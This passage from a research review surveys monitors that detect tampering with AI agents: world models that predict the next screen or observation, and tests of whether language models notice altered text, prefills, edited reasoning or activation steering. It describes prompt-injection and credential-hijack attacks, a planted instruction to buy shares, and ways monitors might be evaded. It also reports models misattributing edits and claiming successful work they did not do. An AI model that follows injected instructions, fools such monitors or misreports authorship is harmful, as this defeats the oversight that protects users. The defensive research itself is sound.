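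In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed attacks in tool responses, including attempts to steal user data or change the task. The attempts to steal data succeeded against GPT-4o 86 percent of the time, but its task completion fell only from 75.5 to 73.1 percent, so an operator who looked only at completed tasks would hardly have noticed. These attacks aim to make the agent do something, not just believe a false value, so their success rates can't be compared directly with the rates for missed faults.

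## Can an agent that predicts its next observation catch a tampered one?

The agents in the last section had no written expectation to compare with a tool's output. Some researchers have used a world model to predict each observation, so that a program can compare the prediction with the actual observation at every step. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) is an early test of this approach on programs that had learned to play five Atari games, including Pong.

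Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a game-playing program choose the wrong move. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the predicted image could easily miss them, because the prediction's own errors may be larger. Lin and colleagues therefore ran the program on both the predicted and the actual image and compared the probabilities it gave each move. Suppose the program would move up with a probability of 0.9 and down with 0.1 based on the predicted image, but with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 based on the actual one. The differences add up to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2, so the monitor raises an alarm. The program can then choose its move from the predicted image and keep playing.

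In all five games, this method worked better than three detectors that examined one image at a time. It ignores changes that don't affect the next move, which avoids some false alarms but would miss a false detail that only matters later. In Pong, detection improved as the image predictor became more accurate. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the game-playing program but nothing about the monitor, and Lin and colleagues left open the problem of attackers who know about the monitor.

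### A login page after the wrong tap

*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that operate phones and websites by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. A password page is normal after an agent taps "Sign in", but the same page after a tap on "View order" may be an attempt to steal the password. The two pages can be identical pixel for pixel, so the monitor has to check whether the page should have followed the tap.

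Their world model, LGWM, never draws the screen it expects. An encoder (a neural network that turns an image into numbers) divides the current screenshot into 512 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. A second network describes the action by its type, any text that goes with it and the position of the tap. From these, the predictor calculates the 512 descriptions it expects for the next screen. When that screen appears, the encoder describes it in the same way, and the monitor calculates

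score = 1 − cosine similarity of the expected and observed descriptions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, an expected (1, 0) and an observed (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, so the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the observation is (0, 1) instead, the score is 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained LGWM on 1.85 million recorded steps in apps and on websites, without any examples of attacks. They had to prevent two shortcuts. First, most of a screen stays the same after a tap, so a model can get a low error by copying the old screen. They therefore weighted changed patches eight times as heavily as unchanged ones. If a tap changes 10 of the 512 patches, this raises their share of the total weight from 2 to 14 percent. Second, the model could describe every screen the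 same way, which would make all its predictions correct and all its scores zero. To prevent this, they penalised descriptions that vary too little and trained another network to infer the action from the descriptions before and after it.

The predictions are still rough. On ordinary steps, the predicted screen's similarity to the real next screen averaged 0.618, while its similarity to the old screen averaged 0.245. A normal step therefore scores about 0.38 rather than 0, so the monitor's threshold must be well above 0.38.

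### A test that no screen detector can pass

To test the monitor, Zhang and colleagues collected 222 pages that ask for passwords or other credentials and used each page twice. In the legitimate case, the page follows the action that led to it. In the hijacked case, it appears in an unrelated recording in place of an action's true result.

A detector that sees only the resulting page must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on this test. It gives each page the same score in the hijacked case as in the legitimate one, so the two sets of scores are identical. With three pages scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, there are nine ways to pair a hijacked case with a legitimate one. The hijacked case scores higher in three pairs, lower in three and the same in three, so counting ties as half gives an AUC of (3 + 1.5)/9 = 0.5. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works.

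The other monitors in the table received the screen before the action, the action and the screen after it. Some are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and they directly classified whether the result fitted the action. The model gWorld-8B instead generates a predicted screen, which a vision-language model then compares with the real one.

| Monitor | AUC on the 222 pairs | Time per decision |
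|---|---|---|
| Any detector that sees only the result | 0.5 | |
| LGWM | 0.987 | 0.017 seconds |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.995 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.988 | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.907 | 1.1 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.880 | |
| gWorld-8B | 0.885 | 113 seconds, plus the comparison |
| Three people, on 40 examples | 0.958 | |

LGWM gave the hijacked case the higher score in 219 of the 222 pairs. It takes 17 milliseconds per decision, so it can check every step an agent takes.

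Gemini and GPT did just as well without committing to a prediction first. The test is therefore good evidence that a small predictor can replace a much larger model at this task, but not that predicting in advance makes a capable model more accurate. These models also had to answer a direct question about every step, which gave them an advantage over the shopping agents in the last section, which missed most silent errors. Asking that question may matter as much as having a prediction.

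### What the score leaves open

The benchmark is easier than the proof suggests because the proof doesn't cover the screen before the action. A classifier given only that screen reached an AUC of 0.796, presumably because real login pages tend to follow certain kinds of screen. But a classifier given both screens and the action, without a prediction, reached only 0.833, so LGWM's prediction seems to add a lot.

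The hijacked pages also came from unrelated recordings, so a page might have stood out because it belonged to another app. A careful attacker would instead copy the login page of the app the agent was using. A real shop may well ask for a password after "View order" because the session has expired, and a monitor that had rarely seen this would raise a false alarm.

If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.987 would mean catching about 79 percent of hijacked pages at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If one page in a thousand were hijacked, about 93 percent of alarms would be false.

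Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the monitor. They argue that such an attacker would have to forge a result that looks right in the model's own representation, which should be harder than showing a plausible page, but they haven't measured how hard. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) gives some reason for caution. The surprise monitor of its similar world model flagged isolated false images in every clip, but when the false images were consistent over time, it flagged only 42 to 59 percent of clips at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

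### Surprising or harmful?

Notifications, loading screens and redesigned pages also differ from a monitor's predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the hijacked cases with cases in which a harmless page from an unrelated recording replaced the true result. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.513. This is expected because the two kinds of page are equally out of place.

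The score measures the size of a mismatch, but the mismatch's direction can also help distinguish harmful from harmless ones. If a mismatch is described by two numbers, (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same size. If the first number tends to rise when a page asks for credentials, a detector can give that number a positive weight and flag only (3, 0). Zhang and colleagues trained a small addition to the model, called a head, on 6,786 labelled examples to learn such weights. The head separated harmful from harmless mismatches with an AUC of 0.953.

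All the harmful examples were pages that asked for credentials, so the head could have succeeded largely by recognising such pages. It must have learned more than that, because it also reached 0.930 on the 222 pairs, where recognising the page doesn't help. But these results don't show that it would recognise other kinds of harm, such as a changed payee or a false account balance. The vision-language models scored between 0.512 and 0.614 on the same comparison, but they had judged whether the result fitted the action, not whether it was harmful.

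### Does a small mismatch mean that the right action ran?

A tamperer could also change the command instead of the screen, for example by moving the agent's tap to another button. The monitor can detect this only if it would have predicted a different observation for the altered command.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by having LGWM predict the next screen from the real action and from a false one, then checking which prediction was closer to the real next screen. The prediction from the real action was closer 89 percent of the time when the false action was of a different type, such as a scroll instead of a tap. It was closer 80 percent of the time when the false action was a tap on a different target, so in one case out of five the wrong tap fitted the result at least as well as the real one. When they moved the tap by only 5 percent of the screen, the figure was 62 percent, where guessing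 would give 50. A slightly displaced tap often hits the same button, so this lower figure isn't necessarily a failure.

A deliberate search can find worse cases. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, took their idea from the self-tickling experiments. They kept the starting point and recorded result of a simulated movement fixed, and searched for nearby actions that gave a smaller prediction error than the action that had produced the result. They found such actions in four simulated tasks, even though carrying them out led to results further from the recorded one.

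A small mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the agent's own command ran. Wang, Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the model during training when nearby false actions had smaller errors, on average, than the real ones. The success rate of one model's plans rose from 67 to 72 percent in a task with a simulated arm and from 81 to 83 percent in an object-pushing task. They did not test whether the penalty helps detect altered commands.

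### Predictions in words

If an agent predicts its next observation as text, a monitor has to decide whether the prediction and the observation agree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, had three language models predict the next observation in two text-based simulations, one of a household and one of a science laboratory. Without help, only 0.4 to 8 percent of the predictions matched the observation word for word. Their system, WorldEvolver, gives the model similar past steps and rules derived from earlier mistakes, which raised exact matches to between 30 and 62 percent. Even at 62 percent, a monitor that required an exact match would flag 38 percent of untampered observations.

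WorldEvolver turns the predicted and received observations into short facts before comparing them. "The fridge 1 is open" becomes (fridge 1, is, open), so differences in wording no longer count. This should reduce false alarms, but a monitor built this way would miss any change to a detail the conversion leaves out.

The system also estimates its confidence in each prediction by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the predicted tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.62. The system shows the agent a prediction only if this mean is above a threshold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used the threshold because poor predictions often made the agent less successful than it was with none. A monitor could use the same mean to ignore mismatches when confidence is low, but they didn't test this.

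In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the predictions come from explicit rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen". In one household task, an agent without learned rules was holding a mug and tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. It predicted that the mug would become cool, observed "Nothing happens" and failed to recover before reaching the limit of 50 decisions. The agent with learned rules predicted that nothing would happen unless it stood at the open fridge. It went there first and finished in ten decisions.

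WorldEvolver and EvoBelief both use a mismatch between prediction and observation to learn, not to detect tampering. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested EvoBelief in a grid world with three keys and a locked door, where the key that opened the door changed without warning after 20 of the 40 episodes. Failed predictions led EvoBelief to drop the old rule and learn a new one. In the three versions of the task, its success rate went from 62 to 95 percent, from 78 to 82 percent, and from 83 to 78 percent after the change.

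This is useful if the world has really changed, but consistent tampering could teach the agent a false rule in the same way. EvoBelief has some protection against this. In household tasks and grid worlds, a rule needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects, so a single false observation can't establish one, but repeated tampering could.

### Foresight before acting

An agent can compare a predicted observation with the real one only after it acts, which is too late if the action was an irreversible payment. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction before the action. Its world model takes a phone screen and a proposed action, describes the likely next screen in words and judges whether the action is safe. If the action is judged unsafe, the agent refuses to continue. SeerGuard never compares its description with the screen that appears.

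In one test, an agent read a post in a photo app that contained a hidden instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. When the agent then tried to open a trading app, SeerGuard stopped it. A monitor that waits for a mismatch would probably have missed this, because tapping the trading app does open it. That monitor would catch the hijacked login page, but SeerGuard would let the agent continue, because it would predict that "View order" shows an order, which is safe. The two methods therefore seem to complement each other.

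SeerGuard's world model correctly answered 76 percent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83 percent for people. On a set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe tasks, it caught 79 percent of the unsafe ones, but only 66 percent of its alarms were correct. That works out to false alarms on about 41 of the safe tasks, or 40 percent. It takes about 1.7 seconds per step, roughly a hundred times as long as LGWM.

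### A monitor without a specific prediction

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, don't predict particular observations at all. They measure how closely an agent's observations, actions and results depend on one another, and watch for a change. Their main measure is

P = I(state, action; next state) / (H(state) + H(action) + H(next state))

Here H is entropy, and I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the state and action together provide about the next state. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms and chooses at random whether to stay or switch. Each of the three entropies is 1 bit. If staying and switching always work, the state and action determine the next room, so the mutual information is 1 bit and P is 1/3. If the agent ends up in the wrong room in 11 percent of steps, the mutual information falls to 0.5 bits and P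 to 1/6.

The researchers tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with eight kinds of disturbance, including outside forces, altered gravity and noise in the observations or actions. Their monitor detected 89.3 percent of the disturbances in 168 trials, while one that used only the robot's reward detected 44.0 percent. The first monitor's median delay was also shorter, at 42 time windows compared with 184. Reward is a slow signal because a robot can keep collecting it for some time after its control has begun to deteriorate.

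Some of this advantage may come from how they set up the comparison. They counted an alarm from any of four related measures as a detection, and four measures are more likely than one to raise an alarm, true or false. They also left out runs in which the measures were unstable before the disturbance began, so the result applies to agents whose normal behaviour is steady.

None of the disturbances came from an adversary, and the formula suggests an easy way to escape detection. P depends on how closely actions and results are linked, not on what the results are. If a tamperer reversed every action, so that "stay" switched rooms, the state and action would still determine the next room. P would dip while the time window contained both kinds of step and then return to 1/3. A prediction of the next room, however, would be wrong at the first reversed step. The fly with the inverted head was in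 a similar situation, because its turns still determined what it saw, but in the wrong direction.

Hafez and colleagues also applied the measure to conversations between language models, using only how often each token occurred. It detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark that the researchers inserted. A false account number would probably be much harder to detect this way, because it changes only one word, while these interruptions change many.

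### When other people act too

So far, most of what the agents observed depended on their own actions. In a shared inbox, a market or a code repository, other people act at the same time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts prediction in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, using records of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. The rules involve no chance, so the other players' orders are the main thing a player can't know.

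The table gives the share of boards that a language model, Qwen3-8B, predicted exactly after training on game records.

| What the model knew | All phases | Phases with much interaction | Phases with little interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every player's orders | 65.1% | 30.8% | 100% |
| One player's orders | 20.8% | 1.8% | 40.0% |

A monitor that flagged any difference from the predicted board would therefore raise a false alarm in about 98 percent of the phases with a lot of interaction. Larger models and longer histories helped little. Also asking the model to predict the other players' behaviour raised its overall accuracy only from 20.8 to 22.9 percent.

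The loss was much smaller on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The same model, trained on trading records, predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same. Its accuracy was 65.5 percent when it knew every trader's orders and 60.2 percent when it knew only one trader's. For a smaller model, knowing the other traders' orders barely helped when the trader had just placed a large order, because that order could move the price by itself. An agent can evidently make better predictions about results that depend mostly on its own action.

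This suggests that the agent should predict only the effect of its own action. The method from the first section, which subtracts what would happen if the agent did nothing, is meant to isolate that effect. However, it needs two predictions, and both depend on what other people do. Ni and colleagues ran a related test, replacing one player's orders and asking how the board would change. When the new orders made no difference to the real outcome, their two trained models still predicted a difference in 52 and 60 percent of cases. When the models were also given the other players' orders, the figures fell to 33 and 29 percent. The two predictions may have included different moves by the other players, and the resulting difference then looked like an effect of the replaced orders.

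### Choosing what to predict and where to keep it

These systems differ in who makes the prediction, how specific it is, how they compare it with the result and what they do about a mismatch.

| System | Who predicts | Form of the prediction | Comparison | Use of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGWM | A small separate model | Numbers that describe the whole screen | Cosine similarity | Alarm |
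| WorldEvolver | A language model | Text | Short facts taken from both texts | New rules |
| EvoBelief | A language model and learned rules | Testable effects of an action | The rule's effect against the raw observation | Revised rules |
| SeerGuard | A separate vision-language model | Text | None | None |
| Coupling monitor | No one | None | Current statistics against earlier ones | Alarm |

The best evidence concerns how specific a prediction should be. In the folder example, "the command will succeed" is too vague to reveal the eighth item. A complete listing, with the size and date of every file, would cause a false alarm whenever another program changed the folder. "These three files will be gone and the other seven will remain" describes only the effect of the agent's action. It would reveal a misspelled filename without causing an alarm over a new log file. But it would also fail to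 reveal a false file that someone had added, so the agent can't avoid every false alarm without missing some tampering.

The evidence on how to make the comparison is weaker. LGWM, which compares numbers directly, beat the models that first generate an expected screen and then have another model judge it. But those models also differed in training and structure, so the type of comparison may not explain the result. The evidence for using a separate predictor is indirect at most, because none of these experiments compared an agent's own predictions with an outside model's. A separate predictor could be safer because it needn't read the agent's whole conversation, where false text might influence it. But it still has to start from the current observation, and if that is false, the prediction may be wrong too.

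EvoBelief freezes its prediction before each test of a rule. WorldEvolver predicts again if the agent switches to a different action, so the prediction is always for the action that runs. No experiment here measured how much freezing the prediction early helps, and Gemini and GPT detected hijacked pages very well without doing so.

Where the prediction is stored matters most when a tamperer can edit the agent's text. EvoBelief keeps its evidence in an append-only record outside the agent and checks predictions against the raw observation rather than the agent's summary of it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues chose this design to make learning reliable, and they tested the system as a whole, so their experiments don't show how much the protected record contributes. Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker couldn't change images the agent had already stored. That may be reasonable for a game-playing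 program, but not for an agent like Codex, whose history is text that a tamperer might edit. None of these experiments included an attacker who could edit the stored prediction.

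## Can a language model tell when its own words have been altered?

The monitors in the last section predicted what an agent would observe next. A language model also predicts its own next input, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same probabilities therefore guide what the model writes and predict what it will read next. If someone swaps the chosen token for another, the model reads a token that it probably wasn't about to write.

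On average, the surprisal of the model's own tokens equals the entropy of its prediction. Suppose it would answer "tea" with a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" with 0.1. Its own answers average 0.47 bits of surprisal, but if a tamperer always writes "coffee", the average rises to 3.3 bits. But a single "coffee" is weak evidence of tampering, because the model would write it one time in ten anyway.

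This mismatch exists whether or not the model responds to it. In experiments, an unexpected word usually changes what the model writes next, but the model rarely writes that someone has altered its text.

### Recomputing or remembering

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes two ways a model could notice a word it did not write. It could recompute what it would have said from the conversation before that word, or it could consult what it computed at the time, including its prediction of that word. Lindsey calls this stored prediction an intention. There are also intermediate cases, since a model can use partly processed information from any stage.

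As a model reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, and a cache stores results derived from them so that the model can use its earlier computations at later tokens. Changing a word doesn't affect the cached results for the words before it. An agent like Codex gets the whole conversation back as text with each request, but rereading the same text produces essentially the same activations, because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. The stored prediction is therefore lost only if the tamperer also edits the earlier text.

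Lindsey tested whether models use these stored results. A Claude model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added an activation pattern associated with "bread" while the model read the sentence. This made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to call the word an accident. In some runs, it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of bread.

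The text was identical with and without the added pattern, so a model that recomputed its answer from the text alone would have given the same verdict both times. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and also tried a pattern for an unrelated word to check whether any disturbance would make the model more accepting. The unrelated pattern didn't have the effect, and neither did the right pattern when it was added after the foreign word, while the model read the question about its intention. The pattern had to be in place before the word, like the false commands that monkeys' brains copied before an eye movement.

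Lindsey suggests that certain parts of the network, called *concordance heads*, may compare the word in the text with the model's earlier prediction. That would make them a comparator in the same sense as in animals. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models.

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses its earlier computations, but less clear evidence that these contain a plan. The added pattern might instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. If the sentence seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a natural answer. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, which would reveal garbled text but not a changed interpretation.

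### An automatic signal and a check on demand

Lindsey's experiment depends on asking the model a direct question. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a reaction that occurs without one. They had five language models read their own and each other's replies to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own replies than when reading another model's.

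This difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) It was also missing from a *base model*, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In one model with published checkpoints, the difference appeared after the first stage of assistant training, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to text elsewhere.

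Part of the explanation seems to be that surprising words make a model less certain. To measure this, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed, added a single token of higher or lower probability, and recorded how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a line:

relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprisal − entropy)/entropy + β

Suppose a = 0.2, β = 0 and the entropy is 2 nats. A token with a surprisal of 2 nats is exactly as surprising as expected, so the entropy stays the same. A token with a surprisal of 4 nats raises the entropy by 20 percent, to 2.4 nats. The real value of a was similar for base and assistant models. But β was strongly negative when the assistant model was about to answer in a conversation, so its entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

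The model also represents this surprise internally. When the researchers pushed its activations towards the pattern for a surprising token, its entropy rose, and when they pushed them towards the pattern for an unsurprising token, it fell. An unexpected word therefore changes the model's next predictions automatically. The signal isn't specific to tampering, because an unlikely word that the model picked would trigger it too.

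Surprise can also build up over a whole reply. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, an assistant model tends to choose the same few foods, while a base model's choices vary more. Asvin G. and Lindsey started the reply with the words "Haggis is". The assistant model was less certain about the rest of its reply when these words followed the open request than when they followed "Describe haggis". The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed a choice it had not yet made.

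They then asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer such requests and report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. To test what the model based this report on, they replaced the cached results for the open request with those for the specific one and left the answer unchanged.

| Answer | Cached request after the swap | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice of food | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
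| A prefilled answer about haggis | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The first kind of swap produced a false alarm in all eight subject areas, though in some only with the right timing. The researchers tried the second kind in the five areas where the model reliably noticed short prefills. After the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

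The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess the answer. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The comparison also seems separate from the surprise signal. When they applied only the part of the swap's effect that lay along the internal representations of surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change. Applying the rest changed the verdict as much as the whole swap did.

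The test is weaker evidence for a stored intention because the swap replaced the question along with any plan to answer it. Anyone who believed the request was "Describe haggis" would be suspicious of an answer about pizza, whether or not they remembered planning an answer. Lindsey's earlier experiment is better evidence because the added pattern concerned a single word and left the request unchanged.

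### Replacing every "the"

If surprise and report are separate, a model could react to altered text without mentioning it, much as skilled typists slowed down after errors that they didn't report. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this by having nineteen open-weight models answer simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with a word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model was tested on 100 questions with each of 101 replacements.

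Nobody told the models about the replacements or asked about them. A jury of three other language models classified the replies. Cetoli also compared the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement with that of an unaltered answer to the same question. The average was higher after replacements in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. An increase of 0.54 nats means that the model's own next tokens were typically about 1.7 times less probable than those in the unaltered answer.

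| Model | Rise in surprisal | Replies that remark on an odd word | Replies that say a word was substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 nats | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 nats | 3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 nats | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 nats | 1% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-14B remarked on the odd word most often, although its surprisal rose only a third as much as gpt-oss-20B's. Across all models, fewer than 0.1 percent of replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 percent became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word, although 12 to 48 percent still contained the right answer. When asked for the capital of Australia, one model began with "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra".

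When models did explain the odd word, they usually gave an innocent cause. One said it had been trying to be playful. Another apologised for writing "Rowboat" when it had meant "That's all!", and a third attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. Cetoli also tried "Mandela effect", the name for a false memory that many people share, as a replacement in case it worked as a hint. The share of replies that remarked on the odd word rose from 16 to 22 percent, but the share that were derailed rose more, from 78 to 89 percent.

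The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models recognised an intrusion into their own text. Garbled text is harder for any reader to continue, and the same rise might occur if a model read someone else's garbled answer. The near absence of correct reports is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. A typo is a sensible guess for a model that has no reason to expect tampering. The program also kept replacing "the" in the explanation, so one model couldn't name the missing word and wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

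### "Me" or "not me"

Models are better at detecting altered text when asked about it directly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found harmless questions on which a model always gave the same preference however the question was phrased, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted text that argued for the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether all of the text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

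Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that it had written. A denial was therefore good evidence of tampering, but a claim of authorship was only weak evidence against it. If half of all texts were altered and the model detected 35 percent of them, a claim of authorship would lower the probability of tampering only from 50 percent to 0.65/(0.65 + 1), or 39 percent.

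These figures come from answers given without reasoning, and they depend heavily on the prompt. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95 percent of the insertions into its reasoning. But warning models about possible prefills before they answered also made them disown more of their own text, so the higher detection rate may come with more false alarms.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's replies in multi-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original replies from substitutes with an AUC of 0.80, the highest of 14 models. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue these conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned a substitute reply, and they did so rarely.

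In agents' records of coding tasks, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, whoever had done it. An agent with this bias would tend to accept a tamperer's text if the task went well, and to disown its own failures. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything in these records, including most of its own successful work, so its high detection rate there doesn't show that it could tell its own work from others'.

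### Edited reasoning

A tamperer has more text to alter when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning passages of four open-weight models and asked the models which passages had changed. The passages dealt with problems in science, mathematics and other demanding subjects.

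Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and often not clearly above it. The edits were large. In some trials, the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, and in others they replaced all of it with another model's. When the models weren't warned that someone might have edited the reasoning, they did no better than chance.

In another test, the models were told that one step had been edited, and how, and had to find it. They located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases on one set of problems. They almost never found a paraphrased step or the place where a step had been deleted. They did far worse when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step than when it was irrelevant. This suggests that the models detect a change of subject much more easily than a break in the argument.

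Napa and colleagues also describe informal 2025 work by Bartosz Cywiński and his colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. These models also rarely mentioned edits to their reasoning, but were more likely to notice an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. This is encouraging because a harmful edit has to affect something. However, a tamperer could change a result by altering a number without contradicting any instruction.

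A model may still answer correctly after an edit it fails to detect. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted models' reasoning in seven ways, some harmless and some adversarial, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models generally recovered. A reasoning model can repair a bad step by working through the problem again, without knowing who wrote the step.

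Napa and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models because the providers don't let anyone prefill the models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's results when prompted suggest some of these models might do considerably better, although Wang and colleagues had to imitate its reasoning in the visible part of the reply.

### Interference inside the model

Someone with access to a model's activations can change what it writes without editing any text. Researchers call this *steering*. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered models towards unrelated topics while they answered simple questions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, restarted its answer, and then stayed on the subject even though the steering continued. It openly restarted this way in 3.8 percent of cases.

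*Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026) gives an example in which the researchers added the concept of human body positions while the model was explaining probability. The model began by relating probability to "the position of the bodies", then wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake", and gave a correct explanation. Like the models that apologised for odd words, it described the error as its own, although the researchers had caused it.

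To find what triggers these restarts, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* paired questions with answers to other questions and identified 26 internal features that responded more strongly to the mismatched pairs. These features appear to detect that an answer doesn't fit the question. Switching them off reduced the share of replies with more than one attempt by 25 percent, so they contribute to the restarts but don't explain most of them. The paper also notes that the model can't distinguish hostile steering from steering meant to make it safer.

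In other experiments, researchers ask a model directly whether they have added a concept to its activations. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, with essentially no false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this kind of test with large open-weight models and found that a model could often detect that something was wrong without identifying the concept. It then tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found a split between detection and identification, which happen in different layers.

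The wording of the prompt matters here too. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a concept early in a conversation and stopped the addition before asking about it, so the only traces were in the cache. By default, this had a negligible effect on the model's answers, although the information was evidently present. After reading an explanation of how a model might access such traces, the model reported 39.9 percent of the additions, with a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent.

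### Do models notice only harmful content?

A model may disown an inserted passage because of what the passage says, not because it can tell that the passage was inserted. This is a concern with attacks that use a prefill to make a model comply with a harmful request. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open-weight models to begin their replies with compliant text, let them continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

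On requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3 percent of the prefilled replies. Qwen3-14B did best, claiming 12.7 percent of its prefilled replies and about 87 percent of its ordinary ones. But the right answer is less clear than in Lindsey's experiment. The model wrote most of the harmful reply itself after the forced opening, so its claim to have intended the reply is partly true.

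The models' explanations often mentioned safety. Llama models mostly wrote that the reply violated their policies, and Gemma models wrote that their safety protocols had failed, while Qwen models tended to write only that they hadn't intended it. Nguyen and colleagues then took six models and removed the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The models almost entirely stopped distinguishing prefilled replies from ordinary ones. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in several models, so the first result doesn't prove that refusal alone was responsible.

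A better test of the objection uses a harmless prefill unrelated to the request. If models react only to harm, they should claim such a reply as their own as readily as an ordinary one. Qwen models did, while both Gemma models in this comparison disowned the harmless prefills at least as clearly as the harmful ones, and Llama-3.1-8B was in between. The objection therefore seems right for Qwen and wrong for Gemma, although Gemma may only have detected that the opening was off topic.

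The wording of the question also changed the results. When Nguyen and colleagues asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not the response had been prefilled. When asked about their intention, the same models often disowned the prefilled replies. They could apparently tell that a reply was wrong for them, but they treated it as their own accident.

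Training doesn't easily fix this. The researchers trained models to answer the question about intention correctly, and all six with at least 8 billion parameters improved. The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became more likely to comply with a harmful prefill, even though the training had rewarded only their answers to the later question.

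### Style, authorship and intention

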